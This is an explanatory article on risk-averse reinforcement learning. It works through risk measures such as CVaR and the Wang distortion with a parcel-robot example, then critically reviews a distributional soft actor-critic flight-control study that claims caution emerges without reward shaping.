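# Risk-averse reinforcement learning as a source of caution without reward shaping

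## What would it mean for an agent to learn caution without being told what is dangerous?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent usually maximises its average reward over many attempts, which can be high even if a few attempts end in disaster. A risk-averse agent instead values an uncertain outcome below its average, so it takes a gamble only if the average reward is sufficiently higher than that of a sure thing. Researchers hope that this change alone will keep the agent out of dangerous states that nobody has pointed out to it. Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) reported an effect of this kind for a simulated aircraft in *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*.

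### A robot with two routes

A robot that carries parcels across a yard can reach the door by two routes. The short one runs along the edge of a loading dock, where the robot sometimes slips off. The other is a long detour on level ground.

The *state* is the robot's current situation (where it is, what it carries). An *action* is a move, and the *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. After every action the robot receives a number, the *reward*, under rules the designer wrote. Suppose a delivery adds 100 points and each step subtracts 1. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends with a delivery or a fall, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. Many systems discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. Here γ is 1, to keep the arithmetic simple.

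The ledge takes 10 steps and the detour 30, so a delivery returns 90 points by the ledge and 70 by the detour. On one ledge crossing in ten, the robot slips after 5 steps and delivers nothing, for a return of −5. The ledge therefore averages 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−5) = 80.5 points, while the detour always returns 70.

An agent that maximises the average takes the ledge, and it is right to, given the scheme it has. It would go on taking the ledge until the chance of a fall passed about 21%. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this criterion *risk-neutral*, because it ignores the variance of the return and everything else about its spread. In symbols, the agent looks for the policy π that achieves

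max E_π[Σ γ^t r_t],

where r_t is the reward at step t and E_π is the average over everything that can happen under π. Their survey includes a small example by Matthias Heger in which the choice is starker than in the yard. Apart from a later reward common to both, one policy averages 311 points and the other 310. The worst case of the first is 44 points, and the worst case of the second is still 310. A risk-neutral agent gives up 266 points of protection for one point of average.

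Whether that is a bad trade-off depends on whether there will be more episodes to average over. A firm with a thousand cheap robots may accept losing a parcel now and then, but a firm with one expensive robot won't, because after a bad enough fall the robot can't make another trip to earn the points back.

To learn which route is better, many current systems train two neural networks together: the policy and a *critic*, which estimates the return that will follow from an action in a state. An ordinary critic would learn only the average return for stepping onto the ledge, 80.5. A *distributional critic* estimates the whole return distribution, which here is a 90% chance of 90 points and a 10% chance of −5. A risk-averse objective needs the distribution because the average doesn't show how likely a fall is or how bad it would be.

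### Writing the danger into the reward

The direct remedy is to punish falls. *Reward shaping* means adding hand-designed terms to the reward in order to steer what the agent learns. With a penalty of 200 points for a fall, the ledge's average drops to 60.5 and the robot goes round. (Some forms of shaping only speed up learning, and provably leave the best risk-neutral policy where it was. This penalty has the opposite purpose.)

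Any penalty above 105 points makes the detour the better choice if the robot slips one time in ten, but if it slips one time in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 1,905 points. So the designer must know that falling off the dock is bad and have some idea of how often it happens, or else choose a penalty so large that the robot avoids ledges it could cross with almost no risk.

In a standard exercise from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent must cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Cliff Walking Problem* is a version with adjustable rewards. When a reader sets the reward for stepping off the cliff to zero, the agent switches to the shortest path, right along the edge. In another setting, raising the reward for reaching the goal does not change its route. The agent avoids the cliff because of a number that a person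 typed in, and it is not always obvious in advance which number matters.

*Domain knowledge* is what a person knows about the task and builds into the agent or its reward, such as the fact that the dock has an edge and gets slippery after rain. According to O'Reilly's *Rewards*, a chapter on reward design, good rewards take deep knowledge of the environment. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 72 papers, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers often leave domain experts to work out the right reward values. They add that the experts often have to work out the right optimisation criterion too, so changing the criterion to avoid designing rewards may still require domain knowledge.

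*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) shows that the idea of caution without a list of dangers is coherent. Designers could hard-code an agent to avoid every bad outcome if they could define them all, but in a complex enough environment nobody can. The paper instead describes an idealised agent that considers many rival models of the world. The agent keeps the most probable models, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and follows the policy with the best worst-case outcome across them. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it will never be the one to make an event happen for the first time, for any event in a class fixed beforehand. The designers need not have described the event or thought of it. However, the calculation is intractable in general, and the agent needs a mentor to defer to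 because pessimism discourages it from trying anything new.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Cohen and Hutter's agent is wary of what it does not know. The robot on the ledge may face a different problem.

Suppose the agent has crossed a million times and has learned that it slips on one crossing in ten. It still cannot tell whether it will slip on the next one. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, the spread in the return that comes from chance in the environment and that more data does not remove. Now suppose the agent has crossed only twice, without slipping. The true slip rate could be one in ten or one in ten thousand, and two crossings are too few to tell which. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrives.

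Villalobos-Arias and colleagues use the example of an agent that falls into a hole to distinguish risk that learning can remove from risk that it cannot. If the same move from the same spot always has the same result, the hole is a danger only until the agent learns where it is, after which the agent can avoid it completely. If the agent slips at random, it can learn the odds of a slip on each route, but not when the next one will come.

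Seres and colleagues argue that, for safe control, it does not matter which kind of uncertainty the critic's estimate reflects, because an agent should assign lower values to both unexplored actions and highly random ones. That seems like the right goal, but a given critic may not achieve it. A critic learns from returns the agent has already collected, so its estimate for a state the agent has never visited could be wide, narrow or wrong.

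### Where caution can go

The penalty for falling puts caution in the reward. There are at least three other places for it.

A *constraint* rules out some policies without changing the reward. The robot still maximises its average return, but only among policies under which it falls on fewer than, say, one crossing in a hundred. García and Fernández describe constraints that cap the variance of the return, keep its average above a minimum, or require that the agent can always get back to where it started, which a crashed helicopter cannot do. They also describe a tax collection system in New York State that worked under legal, business and resource constraints. Somebody has to choose the quantity and the threshold each time, and they count the choice of threshold among the main drawbacks of the approach.

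The *exploration process* is how the agent tries things out while it learns. A common rule is to take a random action with some small probability, but on a ledge one random action can make the agent fall. Designers can start the agent from a sensible policy, show it demonstrations, or have a teacher take over when it strays into unfamiliar states. García and Fernández argue that some outside knowledge of this kind is necessary in high-risk environments, because an agent that learns only from its own random trials has to enter a bad state before it can label it as bad.

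The remaining option is to change the *objective*. The designer keeps the reward, imposes no constraint, and replaces the average return with a summary of the return distribution that gives bad returns more weight. If the robot judged each route by its worst tenth of returns, it would compare −5 for the ledge with 70 for the detour and take the detour, without anyone having told it that the ledge was dangerous. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) give the everyday example of a risk-averse investor, who may prefer a bank account with a low guaranteed rate to a stock with a higher expected return and a chance of heavy losses.

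García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change the optimality criterion and those that change exploration. Risk-averse objectives belong to the first group. Constraints do too, because they count adding a constraint as a change to the criterion, even though the agent still maximises average return. The scheme has no separate category for a penalty that the designer writes into the reward before training, although that is probably what most engineers would try first.

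The two groups also differ in when they protect the agent. Most of the changed-criterion methods in the survey are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training, but allow accidents during it. Such accidents are acceptable in a simulator but much less so with a real helicopter. A risk-averse objective therefore mainly makes the trained agent's behavior safer, and we should not expect it to make training itself safe.

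In practice, people mix these approaches. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines three of them in its title. The safe-learning chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is mostly about constraints and about filters that block unsafe actions. One of its nineteen sections covers risk-sensitive methods, along with two other topics.

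The idea of changing the criterion dates back to at least 1972, when Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* showed how to compute policies that maximise a "certain equivalent", the sure amount that a decision-maker with a fixed attitude to risk would accept in place of a gamble. They assumed the odds were known. Thirty years later, Mihatsch and Neuneier found a version for agents that have to learn the odds as they go. At each step, the agent gives more weight to outcomes that are worse than it expected and less to better ones. Distributional critics are much newer and let a designer try many attitudes to risk on tasks as large as flying an aircraft.

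Uncertain returns and dangerous states often occur together, but not always. Geibel and Wysotzki, for example, built a grid in which the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and entering an error state just ends the episode. García and Fernández point out that heading for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance there than heading for the goals. Every policy also has the same worst case. An agent that avoids variance or guards against the worst case therefore has no reason in that grid to stay away from the error states.

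### The claim in three parts

Seres and colleagues report that their risk-averse controller avoided stall-induced oscillations that a risk-neutral one ran into, and that it ended the episode with a lower return. They also report that it behaved this way "without the addition of human-domain knowledge, e.g. reward shaping". Any of these three claims could be false even if the other two were true.

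**Caution emerges from the objective alone.** One can test this by training agents with the same reward, network design and training environment but different objectives, then placing them near danger and counting the outcomes. If an agent gets a distributional critic and a risk-averse objective in the same step, either could explain its better behaviour. Training is also noisy, so each objective needs several runs.

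**A cautious agent gives up some return.** In the yard, taking the detour lowers the average return by 10.5 points a trip, about 13% of the ledge route's average. For a trained agent, the natural measure is the *end-of-episode return*, the total reward it has accumulated by the time the episode ends. On the dock, the designer accepts a lower return in exchange for caution. A robot that still earns less in a yard with no ledge is merely timid, because it has nothing to avoid there.

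The most ambitious claim is that this kind of caution replaces hand-designed rewards. Testing it requires comparing the risk-averse agent with both an ordinary risk-neutral agent and a risk-neutral agent whose penalty for falling was tuned by a competent designer. The test must also account for what people supplied to the risk-averse agent. The yard robot avoids the ledge because someone decided that a fall forfeits 100 points and that the robot should be judged on the worst tenth of its returns. If they had averaged the worst half instead, the ledge would have scored 71 and the detour 70, and the robot would have gone back to the ledge.

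## How does a risk-averse objective turn uncertainty into avoidance?

A *risk measure* is a rule that turns a return distribution into one number. The yard robot's two risk measures are based on the worst tenth and the worst half of its returns. The agent picks the action with the highest number, so it avoids a dangerous action only if the measure lowers that action's number enough for a safer action to score higher.

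### Four risk measures

Let Z be the uncertain return of an action, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The plainest way to penalise uncertainty is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation:

μ − λσ, with λ ≥ 0.

Penalising σ can make an agent reject a better option, because σ includes deviations above the mean as well as below it. Compare a certain 5 points with a ticket that pays 5 points nine times in ten and 35 points otherwise. The ticket never pays less than 5 and its mean is 8, but its standard deviation is 9, so any λ above a third makes the agent turn it down. *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020 preprint; journal version 2025) describes a measure that penalises only deviations below the mean. If that penalty has a weight of 1, the ticket scores about 5.2 and the agent takes it.

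The second measure, *conditional value at risk* or CVaR, looks at the bad end directly. It uses *quantiles*: for a fraction τ between 0 and 1, the quantile Z_τ is the lowest level that the return stays at or below with probability at least τ. Z_0.5 is the median. The ordinary mean is the average of all the quantiles, and CVaR averages only those up to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Z_τ dτ.

Some papers, including Théate and Ernst's *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and work by Ma and colleagues, define conditional value at risk (CVaR) as the average of all returns no better than the α-quantile. This equals the average of the worst α fraction of returns when the distribution is continuous, but the two can differ when a single return has positive probability. Suppose a robot succeeds nine times in ten and every success earns the same return. Its median return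 is then a success, so averaging all returns no better than the median gives the overall mean instead of the mean of the worst half. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula that handles such distributions correctly. The paper states it for costs; for a return Z, the equivalent is the largest value, over all numbers z, of z − E[max(z − Z, 0)]/α.

The third measure is the *entropic* one:

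−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βZ)], with β > 0.

The exponential grows quickly as the return falls, so bad returns dominate the average. The logarithm then converts that average back into points. Howard and Matheson (1972) called the result the "certain equivalent" for an agent with exponential utility. If Z is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the certain equivalent is μ − βσ²/2.

The fourth comes from the pricing of insurance, where Wang (2000), in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, introduced it. It changes which quantiles the agent looks at. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The *Wang distortion* replaces each fraction τ by

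Ψ(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + ξ),

and the Wang value is the average of Z_Ψ(τ) over all τ from 0 to 1. In words: convert the fraction to a position on the bell curve, slide it by ξ, and convert it back. With ξ = −1 the agent reads the 0.16-quantile where it would have read the median. Every other fraction also slides downwards, so the average falls.

Each measure reduces to the mean when λ = 0, α = 1 or ξ = 0, or as β approaches 0. An agent using any of the last three measures never turns down the ticket, because all the ticket's quantiles are at least 5.

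### Why more spread means a lower score

The Wang measure has a simple form when the return is normal. The quantiles of a normal return are

Z_τ = μ + σΦ⁻¹(τ).

Put Ψ(τ) in place of τ. Since Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ,

Z_Ψ(τ) = μ + σ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + ξ) = μ + σΦ⁻¹(τ) + ξσ.

Now average over τ. The middle term vanishes, because Φ⁻¹(τ) is a standard normal variable when τ is uniform, and its mean is zero. The Wang value is therefore

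μ + ξσ.

Wang gives a slightly stronger version of this result, in which the distorted distribution is itself normal, with a shifted mean and an unchanged standard deviation.

When ξ is negative, an action's score drops by |ξ| for each unit of standard deviation in its return. If two actions have the same mean return, the one with the larger standard deviation scores lower. Seres and colleagues illustrate this with two returns that share a mean and have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. At ξ = −1, the first scores 0.1 below the mean and the second 0.3 below. The agent would still choose the more uncertain action if its mean were more than 0.2 higher than the other's.

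The sign of the parameter that means caution differs between papers. Ma and colleagues use the same formula, but in their convention a positive parameter means caution. Like Wang in *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, they apply the shift to the cumulative probabilities, and raising the cumulative probability of every level makes bad returns more likely. Seres and colleagues apply the shift to the fraction they look up, so a negative parameter means caution because it lowers the fraction and gives a worse return. A setting of 0.75 in the first convention is ξ = −0.75 in the second.

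### Two routes, worked in full

Most dangers do not produce normally distributed returns. Suppose the short route across the yard now returns +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, when the robot falls. The detour always returns 5. The short route's mean is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Its variance is 0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 27² = 81, so its standard deviation is 9. A risk-neutral robot takes the short route because its mean return is higher than the detour's.

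The detour scores 5 under every measure, because a certain return has no spread to penalise. The short route's score depends on the measure and its setting:

| Risk measure | Score of the short route | The robot takes the detour when |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus λ standard deviations | 7 − 9λ | λ is above 0.22 |
| CVaR, for α of at least 0.1 | 10 − 3/α | α is below 0.6 |
| Entropic | −(1/β) ln(0.9e^(−10β) + 0.1e^(20β)) | β is above about 0.037 |
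| Wang | 10 − 30Φ(−1.28 − ξ) | ξ is below about −0.31 |

In the first row, 7 − 9λ drops below 5 when λ exceeds 2/9. For CVaR, the worst share α of trips includes all the falls, which are 0.1 of all trips, and the rest of that share is successes. Its average is (0.1 × (−20) + (α − 0.1) × 10)/α, or 10 − 3/α, which equals 5 at α = 0.6.

The entropic threshold is the positive β at which the score equals 5, so it satisfies 0.9e^(−10β) + 0.1e^(20β) = e^(−5β). With x = e^(5β), this becomes x⁶ − 10x + 9 = 0. The root x = 1 corresponds to β = 0, and the other real root, near 1.203, gives β ≈ 0.037. The formula for normal returns, μ − βσ²/2, would put the threshold at 0.049. The actual threshold is lower because nearly all of the short route's spread lies below its mean.

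For the Wang measure, the quantile is −20 at fractions up to 0.1 and 10 above that. A shifted fraction lands in the bad range whenever Φ⁻¹(τ) is at most Φ⁻¹(0.1) − ξ, which is −1.28 − ξ. This happens for a share Φ(−1.28 − ξ) of all fractions, so the robot scores the route as if a fall had that probability. The score reaches 5 when the pretended probability is one in six. Since Φ⁻¹(1/6) is about −0.97, the threshold is ξ ≈ −0.31. (The shortcut μ + ξσ would have given −0.22, which is wrong here because the return isn't normal.)

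CVaR works the same way, with the agent acting as if the probability of a fall were 0.1/α. At their thresholds, both measures make a robot that falls one time in ten behave like a risk-neutral robot that falls one time in six. A distortion is perhaps easiest to understand this way, as an agent that has the true odds but acts as if they were worse.

A more cautious objective can be less useful if it ignores improvements in safety. With CVaR at α = 0.1, the short route scores −20 whether the robot falls one time in ten or three times in ten, because only the worst tenth of outcomes counts. Under the Wang measure at ξ = −1, reducing falls from three in ten to one in ten raises the score from about −10.5 to −1.7. Ma and colleagues point out that only a fraction of the data can influence CVaR, while the Wang measure gives weight to the whole distribution.

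The entropic measure is inconvenient because the right β depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten and keeps β the same, the entropic threshold falls to 0.0037, while the other three don't change. To choose β, the designer needs some idea of how large the returns will be.

The entropic agent maximises an expected utility, so it changes how much each return is worth but not its probability. The two distortion measures, CVaR and Wang, change the weight that each quantile gets rather than the value of the returns. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trace this difference to the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you prefer X to Y, you must also prefer a lottery between X and some third prize to the same lottery with Y in place of X. People often violate the axiom. Expected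 utility obeys it, while distortion measures replace it with another axiom.

The two routes can illustrate a violation. Suppose a robot uses CVaR at α = 0.5, which gives the short route a score of 4 and the detour 5. Before it sets out, someone flips a coin. If it lands heads, the trip is cancelled and the robot gets 100 points, whichever route it had planned. The worst half of its prospects now consists of exactly the trips that go ahead, so each route scores its average, which is 7 for the short route and 5 for the detour. The robot therefore plans to take the short route. If the coin lands tails, the scores return to 4 and 5, and the robot switches to the detour. A robot with an entropic objective would choose the same route before and after the flip.

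### From a score to a trained policy

The return distributions in the yard were known, but a learning agent has to estimate them. Dabney and colleagues do this with an *implicit quantile network*, which takes a state and a fraction τ as inputs and outputs an estimate of Z_τ for every action. They train it on randomly drawn fractions, so the agent can then read off any quantile. Changing the risk measure only requires changing which fractions the agent draws. For CVaR, it draws them between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1.

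They tested this on Atari games, where the agent can score every joystick move and take the best. An aircraft's control surfaces can take any angle in a range, and Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* that an agent can't sample quantiles for every possible action in such a range. Ma and colleagues' *distributional soft actor-critic* (DSAC) algorithm, which Seres and colleagues used for their aircraft, instead trains a separate policy network to find high-scoring actions.

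DSAC extends soft actor-critic, an earlier algorithm that gives the agent a small bonus for varying its actions so that it keeps exploring. The bonus for taking action a in state s is −η log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the policy's probability density for that action and η, the *temperature*, scales the bonus. The agent stores its experience as transitions (s, a, r, s′), each recording that it took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. Each update draws a batch of these transitions from memory.

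The critic first predicts the return distribution of the action the agent took, as quantiles Z_τj(s, a) at N fractions τ_1 to τ_N.

It then needs something to compare them with. The return from s must have the same distribution as the reward r plus the discounted return from s′. So the algorithm draws a next action a′ from the current policy, reads the quantiles of the return from there, and compares each of them with each prediction:

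δ_ij = r + γ[Z′_τi(s′, a′) − η log π(a′|s′)] − Z_τj(s, a).

These are the *pairwise temporal-difference errors*. Eight fractions on each side give 64 errors, and Dabney and colleagues found that eight fractions were enough for most of the benefit on Atari. Every prediction is compared with every target quantile because each target quantile represents one possible outcome, and each prediction must be placed relative to all of them. Z′ is a slow-moving copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. DSAC in fact trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates for each quantile, since learned values tend to be too high.

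The critic adjusts its predictions to reduce the *quantile Huber loss*:

ρ_τ(δ) = |τ − 1{δ < 0}| · L_κ(δ)/κ.

Here 1{δ < 0} is 1 if the target lies below the prediction and 0 otherwise. L_κ(δ) is δ²/2 when |δ| is at most a threshold κ and κ(|δ| − κ/2) when |δ| is larger, which limits the influence of any single large error.

The weight in front depends on whether the target falls below or above the prediction. Suppose the critic currently predicts 4 points for the short route's quantile at τ = 0.05. One target in ten is a fall, which is below the prediction and has weight 0.95. The other nine are successes, which are above it and have weight 0.05. The downward pull is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the upward pull is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the estimate moves down towards −20. At τ = 0.5 both weights are 0.5, so the upward pull is nine times the downward pull and the estimate rises towards 10. The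 critic's quantiles therefore represent both the usual success and the occasional fall, whereas an ordinary critic would learn only the average return of 7.

Only now does the algorithm use the risk measure. It computes a *distorted action value*, the average of the critic's quantiles at the shifted fractions:

Q^Ψ(s, a) = (1/N) Σ_i Z_Ψ(τi)(s, a).

Suppose the agent uses ten fractions, 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. Without distortion, one of them corresponds to a fall and the average is 7. With ξ = −1, the lowest five become roughly 0.004, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.13. The first four correspond to a fall, and the average drops to −2. The exact value is −1.7, so even ten quantiles give a reasonable approximation.

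Finally, the policy network changes its weights to reduce

L_π = E[η log π(a|s) − Q^Ψ(s, a)],

where the average runs over remembered states and over actions drawn from the policy. Reducing this loss raises the distorted value and keeps some variety in the actions. The policy network computes each action from the state and a random number, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the weights would change the action, and how that would change the score. It never has to try every action. If a slightly gentler turn has a better bad tail, the policy shifts towards gentler turns.

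The two papers differ in the details. Seres and colleagues distort the whole return, including the exploration bonus, and add a term to the policy loss that penalises jerky control. Ma and colleagues train separate quantile estimates for the reward and the bonus, and apply the risk measure only to the reward, so that randomness in the bonus doesn't deter the agent.

### Where the risk preference sits

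The parameter ξ appears only in the policy loss. Setting it to zero gives a risk-neutral agent with the same critic, critic loss and reward. DSAC therefore suits a test in which only the objective changes.

Both the risk-averse and risk-neutral versions of DSAC take the lower of two critics' estimates, which is also a kind of pessimism. The way DSAC does this makes a risk-neutral DSAC agent a poor stand-in for an ordinary soft actor-critic agent. Ordinary soft actor-critic takes the lower of two averages, while DSAC takes the lower estimate at each quantile and then averages. Ma and colleagues note that DSAC's method never gives a higher value.

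The risk preference also affects the critic indirectly. The critic's learning target includes a next action a′ chosen by the current policy, which is cautious, so the critic learns the returns of an agent that will keep acting cautiously. Théate and Ernst, whose agents maximise a weighted mix of the mean and a tail measure, describe the same arrangement. They change only how the agent picks actions, both when it acts and when it computes the learning target.

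Choi and colleagues built a robot whose caution users could adjust while it was running. They gave the risk parameter as an input to both the policy and the critic. The critic needed it because the return distribution depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

A designer could instead build the risk measure into the critic's target, so that each state's value is already reduced for risk when the preceding state uses it. Ahmadi and colleagues plan with such nested measures. Caution then compounds, because the worst tenth of a worst tenth is the worst hundredth. DSAC passes back the unadjusted distribution and applies the measure once in each state, although this is not always equivalent to maximising the measure over a whole episode.

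### Turning away early

A robot needs to become cautious before it reaches a ledge. A risk-averse agent turns away early because each state's return distribution includes whatever may happen later.

Suppose a lane leads from the fork in the yard to the foot of the ledge, with one square in between. Steps towards the ledge carry no penalty, but each step back loses a point, so the detour returns 5 from the fork, 4 from the middle of the lane and 3 from the foot of the ledge. Crossing still returns +10 or −20.

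At first the critic has no record of falls. After the robot has fallen a few times, the low quantiles for crossing drop towards −20. The next time the algorithm replays a stored step from the middle of the lane to the foot, the target for that step includes those low quantiles, so its estimate drops too. Then the same happens to the step from the fork into the lane. The low quantiles spread back one step at a time without any new falls, because the algorithm can reuse old transitions from memory.

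With ξ = −0.5, crossing scores about 3.5. At the fork, the detour scores 5, so the robot takes it. If the robot starts in the middle of the lane, turning back scores 4, so it turns back. If it starts at the foot of the ledge, turning back scores only 3, so it crosses. The danger is the same in all three places, but avoiding it scores lower the closer the robot starts to the ledge.

A more cautious robot, with ξ = −1, scores the crossing at −1.7 and turns back even at the foot of the ledge. Because it turns back there, the critic learns that stepping forward from the middle of the lane gives a certain return of 3, and the fall disappears from the return distribution. The robot still takes the detour at the fork, but only because the lane wastes steps. A trained critic may therefore predict very little spread close to a danger if the agent reliably avoids it from there.

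The robot usually can't rely completely on turning back, because wind may push it sideways or its wheels may slip. Even when it tries to turn back, it will sometimes fall, and more often from a square beside the edge than from one further away. The distribution of returns therefore keeps its bad tail, which gets thicker towards the edge, and the robot learns to keep a margin. Nobody has to specify the width of that margin, which depends on ξ and on how many points the robot loses for a fall.

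Discounting limits how early an agent starts to avoid a danger. A controller that acts 100 times a second with γ = 0.99 multiplies a return one second away, and its spread, by about 0.37. A danger several seconds away therefore has almost no effect on the present choice, however risk-averse the agent is. The designer can raise γ to give later returns more weight, but this also changes what a risk-neutral agent would do.

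The agent's caution starts with falls it has experienced, which lowered its return. The spread the critic learns is mainly aleatoric. Caution also affects what data the agent collects, because the policy that avoids the ledge also gathers the experience. An agent that turns away after a few unlucky early trips may never find out that the crossing is safer than it seemed. Ma and colleagues saw something similar with a simulated walking robot that had to learn to move and navigate at the same time. When trained on the worst tenth of its returns, the robot failed to learn the task in the time allowed, which they attributed largely to the objective discouraging exploration.

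## What did the aircraft experiment behind the claim show?

Seres and colleagues trained their agents to fly a simulated Cessna Citation II, a business jet. An agent receives commands for pitch (how far the nose points above the horizon) and roll (how far the wings tilt), and has to follow them without letting the aircraft slip sideways. It sets the angles of the elevator, ailerons and rudder a hundred times a second, while a separate controller handles the thrust. Each training flight starts at an altitude of 2,000 metres and a speed of 90 metres per second. It lasts 30 seconds, and the commands change at random.

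### The task and the reward

The agent observes seven numbers: its errors in pitch, roll and sideslip, the aircraft's three rotation rates, and the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. It does not observe airspeed or altitude.

Each step costs the agent between 0 and 1 point:

r = −⅓ [min(|e_pitch|/30°, 1) + min(|e_roll|/30°, 1) + min(|e_sideslip|/7.5°, 1)],

where each e is the gap between the commanded angle and the actual one. (The published formula limits each term to between −1 and 0, which would ignore errors in one direction. This is probably a misprint, since a later paper from the same group prints the limits as −1 and 1.) A perfect flight returns 0. The worst possible flight has 3,000 steps at a point each and returns −3,000.

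A wing *stalls* when its angle of attack becomes so large that air stops flowing smoothly over it and lift drops. The reward formula has no term for stalling, losing height or hitting the ground. A stall lowers the reward only if it makes the aircraft miss its commanded angles, so the task is a reasonable place to look for caution that nobody wrote into the reward.

The team trained three groups of ten agents, giving each agent 250 flights, or about two hours of simulated flying. One group used ordinary soft actor-critic. The other two used DSAC, the distributional version, and differed only in their objective, which was risk-neutral in one group and used a Wang distortion of ξ = −0.5 in the other.

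### Training returns

After training, the ordinary agents averaged −149 points a flight, the risk-neutral DSAC agents −122 and the risk-averse ones −118. An agent would score −122 if its pitch were off by about 3.7° throughout the flight and it made no other error.

The clearest improvement was in consistency. Returns had a standard deviation of 177 points among the ordinary agents, 32 among the risk-neutral DSAC agents, and 31 among the risk-averse ones. Since the two DSAC groups are almost identical, the improvement came from the distributional critic. Risk aversion added at most 4 points to the average return, raising it from −122 to −118. With ten agents in each group and a spread of about 32 points, the standard error of that difference is 14 points, so there is no sign of a real effect in either direction.

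The experiment began as a master's thesis, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Seres, 2022), which gives results for two more settings. In one, the agents did not observe the angle of attack. In the other, they observed it and had larger networks, a weaker penalty for jerky control and more quantiles. The table shows the mean return in each setting, with the standard deviation in brackets.

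| Setting | Ordinary | Risk-neutral DSAC | Risk-averse DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack observed | −149 (177) | −122 (32) | −118 (31) |
| Angle of attack not observed | −148 (78) | −138 (41) | −145 (69) |
| Observed, with larger networks | −1,778 (6,170) | −292 (608) | −295 (117) |

Risk aversion did not improve mean return in either of the extra settings. In the middle row, the risk-averse agents' returns varied more than the risk-neutral agents' did. The one result in favour of risk aversion is in the last row, where the risk-averse agents' returns varied much less, and Seres reports a p-value of 0.00002 for the difference. However, that p-value comes from a test of variances, which a single outlier can dominate. Nine risk-neutral agents near −100 and one near −2,000 would produce almost exactly the reported mean and spread, and most of the risk-neutral agents would then have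 flown better than a typical risk-averse one.

None of this counts against the claim about caution, because the training commands were ordinary manoeuvres, in which a cautious agent may have little to avoid. A large drop in routine flying performance would have been a worse sign, but risk aversion did not cause one.

### The near-stall test

Seres and colleagues tested trained DSAC agents for caution with a manoeuvre that leads towards a stall. The commands keep the wings level and the nose high, so the aircraft climbs and loses speed. At 60 seconds, the pitch command is 45°, which the aircraft cannot reach without stalling and starting to oscillate.

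The risk-neutral agent tried to follow the 45° command anyway. It deflected the elevator further, and the aircraft began to oscillate and lost altitude. The risk-averse agent held the angle of attack at about 10° and kept climbing steadily. It had collected more reward than the risk-neutral agent in the first half of the flight, but it lost that lead after the 45° command and finished the episode with a lower return. The authors plot this loss but don't give a number for it.

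The reward formula suggests why the safer flight scored lower. An aircraft loses a third of a point per step for any pitch error of 30° or more, however large. Under a 45° command, it loses the full third whenever its nose is at 15° or lower. With the wings level, pitch is the angle of attack plus the angle of climb, so an aircraft that holds a 10° angle of attack in a 5° climb has its nose at 15° and loses about 33 points a second. An agent that pulls harder can't lose any more points on pitch, and it gains some whenever the nose swings above 15°. The reward doesn't penalize the altitude it loses. The risk-neutral agent was therefore probably doing well by the reward it had, like the yard robot that takes the ledge.

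The authors write that the risk-averse agent gave up reward to avoid states with high uncertainty, but the agent does not estimate uncertainty while it flies, because DSAC uses the critic only in training. The trained policy network converts seven observations into three control angles, and any caution is already in its weights. In this case, training with a risk-averse objective produced a network that responds more gently to a large pitch error at low speed. This may be because the critic had learned that hard pulls lead to widely spread returns, or it may be a side effect of training that happened to help in this manoeuvre. A plot of two flights is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

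The discount factor of 0.99 per step also limits what the agent could have learned to avoid. The critic's estimates can reflect the unpredictability a hard pull causes over the next second or two, but not the aircraft hitting the ground half a minute later.

### Which agent flew the test?

The hyperparameter table in Seres and colleagues gives a single risk-averse setting, ξ = −0.5, but the caption to the near-stall graph in the thesis labels the risk-averse agent ξ = −2.0. The two accounts of the test otherwise match in every detail, including the 45° command at 60 seconds and the 10° angle of attack, so they probably describe the same flight.

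For a normally distributed return, the first setting subtracts half a standard deviation from the mean, and the second subtracts two standard deviations.

If the thesis label is right, the training return of −118 belongs to a different, much less risk-averse agent than the one that avoided the oscillations. We would then not know from the table how well the cautious agent performs in routine flight, nor would we know whether ξ = −0.5 is enough to change anything near a stall. Seres trained agents with several values of ξ and found that strong distortions neither helped nor harmed learning, which is some reassurance about routine flight. But the thesis compares those agents by their learning curves, and the near-stall comparison has only one risk-averse setting.

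Even with the right label, one manoeuvre is weak evidence for a general claim. The authors do not report how many of the ten agents in each group behaved as described. They also did not fly a few hundred steep climbs and count how many ended in a stall, a dive or a crash. The near-stall comparison did not include the ordinary soft actor-critic agents.

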